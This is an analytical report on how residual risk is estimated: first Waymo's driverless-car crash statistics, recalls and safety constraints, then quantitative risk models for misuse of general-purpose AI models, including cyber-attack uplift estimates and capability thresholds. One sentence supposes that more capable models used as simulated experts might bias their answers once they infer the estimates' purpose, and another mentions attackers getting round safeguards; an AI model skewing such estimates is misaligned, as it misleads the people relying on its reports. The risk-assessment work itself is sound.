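Waymo has published its criteria but not the targets for them, so outsiders know roughly how the company estimates residual risk but not how much it accepts. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators will have to agree on minimum benchmarks, but must first agree on what to measure.

That is a fair reason not to present Waymo's targets as a standard for everyone, but it does not explain why Waymo can't publish them as its own. In 2020 the company gave a more commercial reason for withholding part of its method, describing the scenarios and metrics in its collision avoidance test as proprietary. A competitor might learn something from 13,000 scenarios, but would learn much less from a maximum rate of serious collisions.

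Waymo has different people write the safety case and run the tests, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work for Waymo, however, and even an honest reviewer inside a company may find it hard to tell the board that its threshold is too lax.

Waymo (2025) reports that it also brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, to audit how it manages its safety case. The auditors read policy documents and interviewed staff, and found that the programme followed an industry guide and an international standard on assurance. They also spent several days observing the remote staff who advise the cars in unusual situations. This is useful evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures. But the company does not report that the auditors checked its risk targets or recalculated its predicted crash rates, so the audit is no evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

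Other developers have published parts of their arguments. Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, has released the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik, a driverless delivery company, has announced a framework for having its safety case assessed. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) also cites safety reports from Aurora and from Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo. These documents do not make it easy to compare the companies' risks. An expert from Japan told Song and colleagues that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor configurations or test procedures.

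Waymo could make its process easier to check by publishing the collision rates it predicts for each release before the cars go into service. Anyone could then compare the predictions with the crash record, without Waymo having to reveal any scenarios.

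## Crash rates and incidents of driverless cars in service

Waymo's cars have driven far enough for researchers to compare their injury crashes with those of human drivers, and the comparison strongly favours the cars. Yet in November 2026 California barred them from its freeways as a danger to the public because they kept making one kind of mistake. Both judgments can be right, since cars can have a better crash record than human drivers and still repeat a dangerous mistake.

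### Injury crashes per million miles

The latest comparison on Waymo's website covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It includes crashes regardless of who caused them or whether the injured person was inside or outside the Waymo car.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
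|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row rests on very few crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 of them over the same distance, and Waymo had 3. A fleet with a true average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 could plausibly have had 3, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from

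1 − 8.8/58 ≈ 85% to 1 − 0.6/58 ≈ 99%.

Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, where human drivers would have had 1,024. That is a reduction of about 82%, with an uncertainty interval of 79% to 85%, so chance cannot explain the difference. However, the interval does not account for errors in the human benchmark.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was smaller for injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, with 88 compared with an expected 169. There were 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

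Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those in the benchmark. These shares don't show whether driverless cars are more prone to rear-end crashes, because a type of crash can become rarer and still make up a larger share of the total if other types fall faster. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports to NHTSA, and it acknowledges that the mix does not measure crash rates.

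The latest peer-reviewed version of Waymo's comparison, published in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. The company's later figures are similar.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to support a separate claim about deaths. The company points out that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the main causes of fatal crashes. A large fall in deaths is therefore likely, but this is an inference from less severe crashes. A rare software fault could kill people without first showing up in the injury rate.

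### How the human benchmark is built

The benchmark starts from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, and leave out freeways. Since dense neighbourhoods have more crashes, they give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. For the any-injury figure, they also adjust for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

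Human benchmarks for driverless cars count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless taxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as bad compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first figure would understate the human rate by about 40%.

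Only a very large error in the benchmark would reverse the conclusion. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The result also depends on San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The city accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes but less than a third of the miles. If its true rate were half as high, the overall reduction would still be about 75%.

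Other gaps are harder to fill. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data don't include the time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The comparison therefore shows how the cars do against present traffic, but not directly whether they meet the "competent and careful" standard in the UN and British rules. To match the cars, careful drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's. That is a large reduction to expect from careful driving, though no one has measured it.

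Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. If a taxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash counts for neither side of the comparison. The figures pool many software versions, so a fault present in only one version may barely affect them.

### Insurance claims and outside criticism

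Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This suggests that having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

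The Swiss Re study is not independent, because Waymo took part in it. But Waymo publishes its list of crashes and its mileage, so other researchers can repeat the comparison of crash rates.

The precision of a comparison between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's much smaller fleet has had. In Waymo's own illustration, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles give almost the same confidence interval whether the human benchmark covers 100 million miles or trillions. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo's total mileage was only about 0.004% of what Americans drive in a year, but this matters less than it seems to. A better reason for caution is that all the miles come from a few cities with hardly any snow, so the results may not hold in snowier cities such as Minneapolis.

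The group also points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure, whereas an ordinary car always carries at least a driver. Waymo replies that its airbags go off even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but empty trips could still have a small effect on the injury figures.

A more basic limit is that crash rates count only crashes, not near-misses. Missy Cummings, a robotics expert and former safety adviser at NHTSA, notes that the agency gets details of crashes from companies' mandatory reports but learns about near-misses from the public, for example through videos of Waymo cars driving the wrong way down a street.

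### Cruise and the San Francisco fire department

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The taxi braked hard but struck her too. Koopman and Widen recount that after stopping, the taxi lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and the company recalled its software.

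In a table of crash rates, this would appear as one serious injury crash, started by a human driver. Cruise tried to present it as a freak event. Koopman and Widen reply that a vehicle that has just hit someone should never move off until it has located them. That rule applies after any collision with a pedestrian, even if the original collision was very unusual.

That summer, San Francisco's emergency services had reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later counted 74. None definitively harmed anyone, but they risked delaying crews and took up time that crews needed for the emergency. Elsewhere, a robotaxi dragged downed power lines and barrier tape along a street, and another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

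Eleven of the 74 incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, though they add that the district has some of the most emergency calls in the country, which may explain much of the concentration. Like many incident counts, the 74 reports can't show whether the taxis were worse than other traffic, because nobody recorded how many emergency scenes the taxis passed without trouble or how often human drivers got in the way. They do show that the taxis repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews.

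### School buses

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. An existing feature kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus was sometimes classified as blocking the bus and drove on while the red lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo received 12 citations for this, and no collisions resulted. In November it updated every affected car within 12 days, and in December it formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

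Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA, then wrote to ask Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall.

The violations continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, the car then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other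 vehicles also passed the bus during the stop. Compared with human drivers, the Waymo car did no worse than the traffic around it, and briefly did better, but it still broke a rule that exists to protect children.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the incidents it knew of came after the update. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

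### Emergency scenes and closed freeways

NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless cars on 8 July about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, a term used in ISO 21448, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases". The letter named no company, but Axios considered Waymo the obvious target in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026).

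Waymo's cars meanwhile had trouble on freeways. According to Jacobs in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones*, one car was involved in an incident on 11 April, five more had similar incidents in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo paused its freeway service in May, decided on a recall in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

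The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In one case, three cars entered an active construction zone. A day later, another car tried to get past police who were slowing traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

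On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no final remedy at the end of November. The other followed a collision and concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Waymo had already updated the software for that recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

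### The American test for a recall

NHTSA acts against a vehicle when it finds that the vehicle breaks a federal standard or has "a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety". The federal standards mostly test the equipment of conventional cars, so cases about automated driving usually depend on whether there is such a defect. Koopman and Widen explain that the agency looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of harmful events. It has not historically asked whether the vehicle as a whole causes less harm than what it replaces, which is a requirement known as positive risk balance.

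Recalls of ordinary cars work the same way. Suppose a model has half the usual death rate, but its seat-belt latch sometimes opens in a crash and kills two people a year. The manufacturer cannot keep the bad latch just because the rest of the car saves more than two lives. The useful comparison is to the same car with a good latch.

For Waymo, the equivalent is to compare the fleet before and after the school bus update. The company's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided to recall the software. Whatever the board concluded from those figures, Waymo could install a fix in days, so it had little reason to accept even a small extra risk to children.

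A recall does not necessarily take cars off the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet and can install new software without a garage visit, sometimes before it files the recall paperwork. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. All the affected cars had already received an interim remedy.

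But the test does not define how many incidents make a pattern or how much risk is unreasonable, and it generally works only after the cars have gone into service. A fault that causes one terrible accident in a billion miles may not produce a pattern.

NHTSA also investigates individual crashes. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. In the crash statistics, this is one pedestrian injury, a category in which Waymo has 93% fewer crashes than human drivers. The investigators may instead consider whether the car should have been going more slowly past a school at drop-off time, which the 93% figure does not measure.

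### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen want the definition of safety to cover such cases. They consider a system acceptably safe if it satisfies a set of constraints. These normally include a limit on total risk, but a system that stays within that limit is still not acceptably safe if it breaks another constraint.

Koopman and Widen imagine an automated driving system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Suppose a region has 100 road deaths a year, 16 of them pedestrians. With the new system, it would have 50, including 32 pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else would fall from 84 to 18. The system would easily pass a positive risk balance test, but it would make people in cars safer by putting pedestrians at greater risk. Koopman and Widen say only that some of those affected would object, even though total harm had fallen. Hansson's argument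 about consent gives pedestrians good grounds to object, since many of them would bear a larger risk and get little in return.

Waymo's record is unlike this example, because its crashes with pedestrians have fallen more than its crashes overall. The example is closer to the situation of firefighters and road workers, who may face new dangers that no published crash rate measures separately.

The proposed definitions change several terms in the existing standards:

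| Term | Existing standards | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Good enough to reach the overall risk level set in the safety case (UL 4600) | Meets all safety constraints, with a safety case to show it |
| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity (ISO 26262) | Probability of a loss, or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders |
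| Harm or loss | Physical injury or damage to people (ISO 26262) | Any adverse outcome, including damage to property and negative effects on society |
| Safety case | Argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment (UL 4600) | Argument that engineers have made the system meet a comprehensive set of safety constraints |

A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. It could be a maximum risk for each hazard, a positive risk balance, or a rule such as pulling out of the way of a fire engine with its siren on, regardless of the collision risk the software estimates. Under the wider meaning of loss, the San Francisco reports belong in the safety case even though nobody was hurt. Including patterns of losses lets an engineer object to many small harms that fall on the same group.

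Sensible safety constraints can conflict. The school bus violations came from a feature that kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles but overrode the requirement to stay stopped while children board. Koopman and Widen treat safety as an optimisation problem with many constraints, but their definitions don't include a rule for which constraint should take precedence, or whose requirements count when stakeholders disagree.

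Most constraints still need a numerical threshold. No fleet, human or automated, will obey the law at every school bus forever, so somebody has to decide whether, for example, one violation in 10,000 encounters is tolerable. The acceptance threshold then becomes many smaller thresholds, one for each constraint. This is more work, but it stops a good average from hiding a bad result for one group.

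### Whether constraints cost lives

The most serious objection to Koopman and Widen is that rejecting a system with fewer total deaths kills people. In the example, if a regulator refused the new system, 100 people a year would die instead of 50. A family that loses someone in an ordinary car crash can fairly ask why a rule about the distribution of deaths mattered more. Waymo estimated in 2026, when its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, that it was preventing about one serious injury crash every 8 days. At that rate, stopping all its cars for a month would lead to about four more such crashes, if passengers travelled just as far in ordinary cars.

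How strong this reply is depends on whether the developer can fix the fault. Suppose that programming the cars to slow down near pedestrians would cut pedestrian deaths from 32 back to 16, while a few more rear-end crashes raised the other deaths from 18 to 22. The total would be

16 + 22 = 38,

which is better than both the old traffic and the unconstrained system. Enforcing the constraint would then save lives. If the change took a year and the regulator allowed no cars on the road until it was ready, the delay would cost 50 lives, and saving 12 a year afterwards would take just over four years to make up for it. If the cars could start at once and receive the update later, nobody would have to die for the delay, but the company would have less reason to hurry. A deadline, with suspension as the penalty for missing it, would deal with part of that problem.

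If no fix exists, the regulator must choose between 50 extra deaths a year and a system that kills twice as many pedestrians. The system would be unacceptable under Koopman and Widen's definitions if pedestrians' safety were among the constraints, but they give no argument that would satisfy the people it would have saved. A regulator that accepts the definitions could still allow the system as an exception, provided it said openly which constraint it was breaking and why.

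The incidents on Waymo's record have mostly been easier to deal with than this. The school bus update took days to install, and a pause at school times in one city would have affected only a small part of the fleet's driving. The freeway ban is broader, but the argument about lost lives is also weak there, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers. Its existing comparison covers only surface streets. Nobody can yet say how many injuries the ban causes or prevents, and some passengers will take the same taxis on slower roads, where there is good evidence that the taxis are safe. California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults behind the incidents.

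## Estimating the residual risk of general-purpose AI models

Waymo's crash rate comes from cars that do one job on streets the company has chosen. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot or a coding agent, can draft a letter, check a tax return or help somebody break into a hospital's computer network. Nobody has a comparable record of harm for such a model, so researchers have started to build risk models instead. In a risk model, they split a possible harm into steps, estimate each step and calculate the total risk.

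### Why the methods for cars do not carry over

A crash rate per mile is useful because one mile of city driving is much like another. Uses of a general-purpose AI model are less uniform, because users choose its tasks and can change them at any time. Safety standards call for developers to begin by describing the intended use and foreseeable misuse, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A frontier system's capabilities also depend on the prompt, the tools connected to it and the software around it.

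Misuse is also deliberate, so failure rates from ordinary use don't predict it well. The harm depends partly on how many people want to cause it, which no test of the AI model can measure.

The worst harms, such as an engineered pandemic, have no track record from which to estimate their risk. The failure-free bound does not help, because nobody can run thousands of trials of a pandemic, and a year without one is weak evidence about next year's AI models.

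Those models may be far more capable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished in 10 attempts. The company's Mythos Preview, released two months later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. Lee and colleagues point out that aircraft engineers specify what a control system will do before they build it, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's abilities after training. A single model's score also depends on the test conditions, since letting models process ten times as much text during the attack improved their results by up to 59%.

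Most frontier developers test what a model can do and add safeguards once it reaches a capability threshold. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, objects that these tests measure a source of risk but not the resulting harm, so they cannot show whether the safeguards are sufficient.

### Building a risk model

SaferAI's alternative has six steps, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025):

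1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyber attacks this could give 560 combinations. The team kept nine, favouring attacks that were common in the past and that AI seemed likely to help with.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the harm per success. Then split the probability into the stages an attacker has to complete.
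3. Estimate every quantity for attackers who do not use AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose test scores that could indicate how much an AI model would help at each stage.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test tasks up to a given difficulty. Researchers call the increase "uplift".
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm and repeats this many times, which produces a spread of possible totals.

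If an attack needs every stage to succeed, the probabilities multiply, so small improvements at each stage can produce a much larger improvement overall. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of five stages succeeds about 8% of the time. An AI tool that raised each chance to 70% would more than double that, to about 17%. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances p and q, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

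The fifth step, expert elicitation, is the most laborious. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and states how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The group then discusses the answers with experienced forecasters, and everyone estimates again. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this on a single step of an attack on a large company.

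SaferAI also tested whether its reviewers were paying attention by secretly falsifying three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but it shows only that the expert could spot figures that looked wrong to a specialist, and specialists can share mistaken beliefs.

### An invented fraud example

Suppose a company wants to release an AI model that writes convincing messages, and an authority will accept at most $25 million a year in additional losses from one kind of fraud. Experts supply the figures below and are 90% sure of each range.

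| | Without the AI model | With it, best estimate | With it, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 1,000 | 1,200 | 960 to 1,500 |
| Attempts per fraudster a year | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 to 4,500 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.075% to 0.3% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 to $6,250 |

The yearly losses are

without: 1,000 × 2,000 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $10 million

with: 1,200 × 3,000 × 0.0015 × $5,000 = $27 million.

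The central estimate of the additional loss is therefore $17 million, which is below the threshold. For simplicity, the uncertainty calculation treats the $10 million as exact. It also assumes that the experts' errors in the four quantities are independent, and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. Under these assumptions, the additional loss has a 90% range of about $1 million to $54 million, and the chance that it exceeds $25 million is about 31%.

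Whether the AI model passes depends on what the authority requires. It passes if the central estimate has to be below the threshold, but fails if the company has to be 95% sure that losses will be below it. It also passes if the authority uses the average over all the simulated outcomes, which is about $21 million. The average is higher than the central estimate because losses can turn out much higher than expected but can't fall below zero.

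The result depends heavily on the assumption that the four quantities are independent. A more capable AI model might attract more fraudsters, let each of them send more messages and make each message more convincing. If all four rose and fell together, the upper end of the range would be about $117 million and the average about $32 million, so the AI model would fail on the average as well.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the success rate, which the company could study by having volunteers attempt mock frauds with and without the AI model. If the study made the success rate as certain as the number of fraudsters without changing the best estimate, the upper end of the estimated range would fall from $54 million to $37 million, still above the threshold. The company would then have to add safeguards or persuade the authority to accept less certainty.

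### What SaferAI's cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached for the study took part. Each made about 50 estimates for a single scenario, in which a criminal group attacks a small company and demands a ransom. According to SaferAI's summary of the project, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, assessing one such scenario takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

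For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. The inputs were scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of late 2025 than when they had no AI. Phishing showed the largest increase. Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The narrower ranges excluded some of the very high values that had raised the baseline average, so at least part of the fall comes from the method.

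Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransom attack on a small company. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. If the simulated experts' estimates were similarly low for the other eight models, those models understate the risk.

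The human experts disagreed most about quantities, especially when the question concerned more capable AI. One expert, who apparently hadn't noticed the baseline, gave a value only a third as large. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

These figures also aren't strictly residual risk, because the risk models assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying a freely downloadable model. A developer would still have to estimate how many attackers its safeguards stop.

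### Larger claims about cyber attacks

Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, studied a single severe scenario in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. The researchers asked a small group of security experts and forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write the rare kind of exploit that such worms need. Under this assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The survey did not establish whether any AI model could help attackers this much.

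Anterola and colleagues estimated that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime. They compared this with the $1 billion figure in California's law on catastrophic AI risk. However, the law's figure refers to damage from a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion would come from huge numbers of small frauds and infections.

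Their baseline comes from Lukosiute's *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), which puts worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the bottom of that range, the estimate of additional harm falls to a fifth, or $13.6 billion, which is still far above $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues also made their own guesses about how much AI helps each type of attacker, and they did not calculate a range for the result. They left out AI's help to defenders, but removing all simple fraud and common infections, where defenders' AI is probably most effective, still leaves about $18 billion.

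The conclusion would be wrong if public access raised cybercrime by less than 0.2%, which would keep the additional harm below $1 billion on a baseline of $500 billion. That would be a surprisingly small effect for an AI model that can carry out a whole network attack, unless defenders gain nearly as much as attackers. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* mentions a much laxer threshold, a 10% increase, as a possible trigger for safeguards. On the same baseline, that would be $50 billion.

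Anterola and colleagues also include a factor for how the developer releases the AI model. To bring the harm down to $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to

1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of what public access would give them. Whether any real system of identity checks and monitoring achieves this is unknown, because nobody has published the necessary measurements.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any numerical risk estimate. An attacker has to complete several stages, and existing tests of AI models mostly cover the early stages, which depend on information. The later stages depend on physical materials and laboratory skill. If the laboratory work remained nearly impossible, AI could make planning much easier but barely change the overall chance of success. However, an attacker may have several ways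 past a difficult stage, so treating it as one fixed obstacle would underestimate the risk.

A broader approach is to have experts estimate the overall risk without breaking it into steps. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how likely different levels of harm were over five years for risks ranging from discrimination to system failures. This approach covers many risks that nobody has modelled step by step, but when two experts disagree, their overall estimates alone don't show which step they disagree about.

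### Limits borrowed from aviation and nuclear power

SaferAI points to two industries that already use numerical limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for core damage is less than once per 10,000 years of operation for each reactor.

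Applying these numbers to AI would require choosing a unit of use. If a billion people each used an AI model for an hour a week, one catastrophe per billion hours would mean 52 catastrophes a year. A yearly limit for each model avoids this problem, but the total risk then grows with the number of models. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, 200 models could together have a 2% chance of a catastrophe every year. The harms also differ, since a reactor's containment building can keep a damaged core from hurting anyone outside.

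A more basic objection is that those industries had failure data. Engineers knew how often pumps, valves and generators broke down, and could list most of the ways a plant could fail. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), frontier AI lacks both kinds of knowledge because it works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. A developer that promised to stay below one failure per billion hours could not show that it had kept the promise.

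Defenders of the comparison reply that nuclear engineers also started with poor evidence. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first large study to calculate the probability of severe reactor accidents. One adviser had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about. The accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such events.

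This is a good argument for attempting the calculation, but the nuclear analysts had better data. They had little experience of meltdowns but plenty of experience with valves. For cyber attacks, data are scarce even on the parts, since criminals rarely publicise their failed attempts and victims often keep quiet. Attackers, unlike valves, might also change their behaviour when defences improve.

### What remains unsolved

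Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray, who led SaferAI's studies, co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from people who build these risk models.

The hardest problem they describe is validation. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Even predictions about cybercrime, which happens every day, are difficult to check. An extra $1 billion in damage would be undetectable in a total that could be anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The boldest predictions are the easiest to test, because a predicted tenfold increase would be easy to refute. As more criminals use AI, it will also become harder to estimate how much damage they would do without it.

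Researchers can still check parts of a risk model. A controlled trial with novice hackers could show whether the experts were right about one stage of an attack, even if it did not measure the yearly total.

Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, as in the first version of the fraud example. Jackson and colleagues doubt that they are, because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for links between pairs of quantities takes more estimates, up to 10 for a model with five quantities and 45 for one with ten. If experts can only guess at these links, including them may add more error than it removes.

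Splitting a scenario more finely has a similar drawback. Narrower questions are easier to answer, but when data is weak, a detailed risk model can look more accurate than it is. Every set of scenarios also leaves some out. The workshop participants suggested that many current results may therefore be lower bounds. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to show that risk is below a threshold, because a lower bound can only show that risk is above it.

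Risk models also go out of date. SaferAI used Cybench scores of about 55% for the best AI of late 2025, and treated an AI model that could solve every task as a future case. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues had dropped the test as too easy. Most workshop participants thought that updates should follow new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only a fixed schedule.

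Using language models as experts would make updates cheaper, but the models supplying the estimates may share the blind spots of the model being assessed, because they are the same kind of system. More capable models might also bias their answers if they could infer what the estimates were for.

### Whether rough numbers help

SaferAI argues for rough numbers because they help expose disagreements. People who use words like "safe" or "meaningful" help to criminals may have very different numbers in mind. Once they write down figures for each step, they can see where they differ and look for evidence there. When a result is inconvenient, a developer also finds it harder to reinterpret "$25 million a year" than "meaningful".

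The best criticism of SaferAI's approach comes from a commenter on its summary, who signs as Fabien. SaferAI had said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien replied that if experts agree on the narrow facts but not on the total, they must disagree about how to combine the facts. The organisers choose the method of combining them, so the multiplication hides a disagreement that a direct question would reveal. Fabien would ask experts directly for the yearly damage and have them explain their reasoning.

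Fabien also argued that leaving out one important consideration can do more harm than misjudging every number in the calculation. The fraud example supports this, because its table leaves out how banks and fraudsters might react. If banks blocked 40% of the frauds that would otherwise succeed, the additional loss would fall from $17 million to about $6 million. If easy profits attracted twice as many fraudsters, the loss would rise to $44 million, which would put the AI model well over the threshold.

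SaferAI answered that experts who give only a total may have quite different scenarios in mind, and that a total does not show which step a safeguard should target. It also cited older research in which people made better estimates after breaking a question into parts. However, it conceded that combining the parts might lose any accuracy gained by asking narrower questions.

Asking for both kinds of estimate would be sensible, since a large gap between them is a sign that the calculation has left something out. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might produce different estimates of total damage but both show that identity checks would prevent more of it than slower responses would, which is enough for a developer to decide what to build first.

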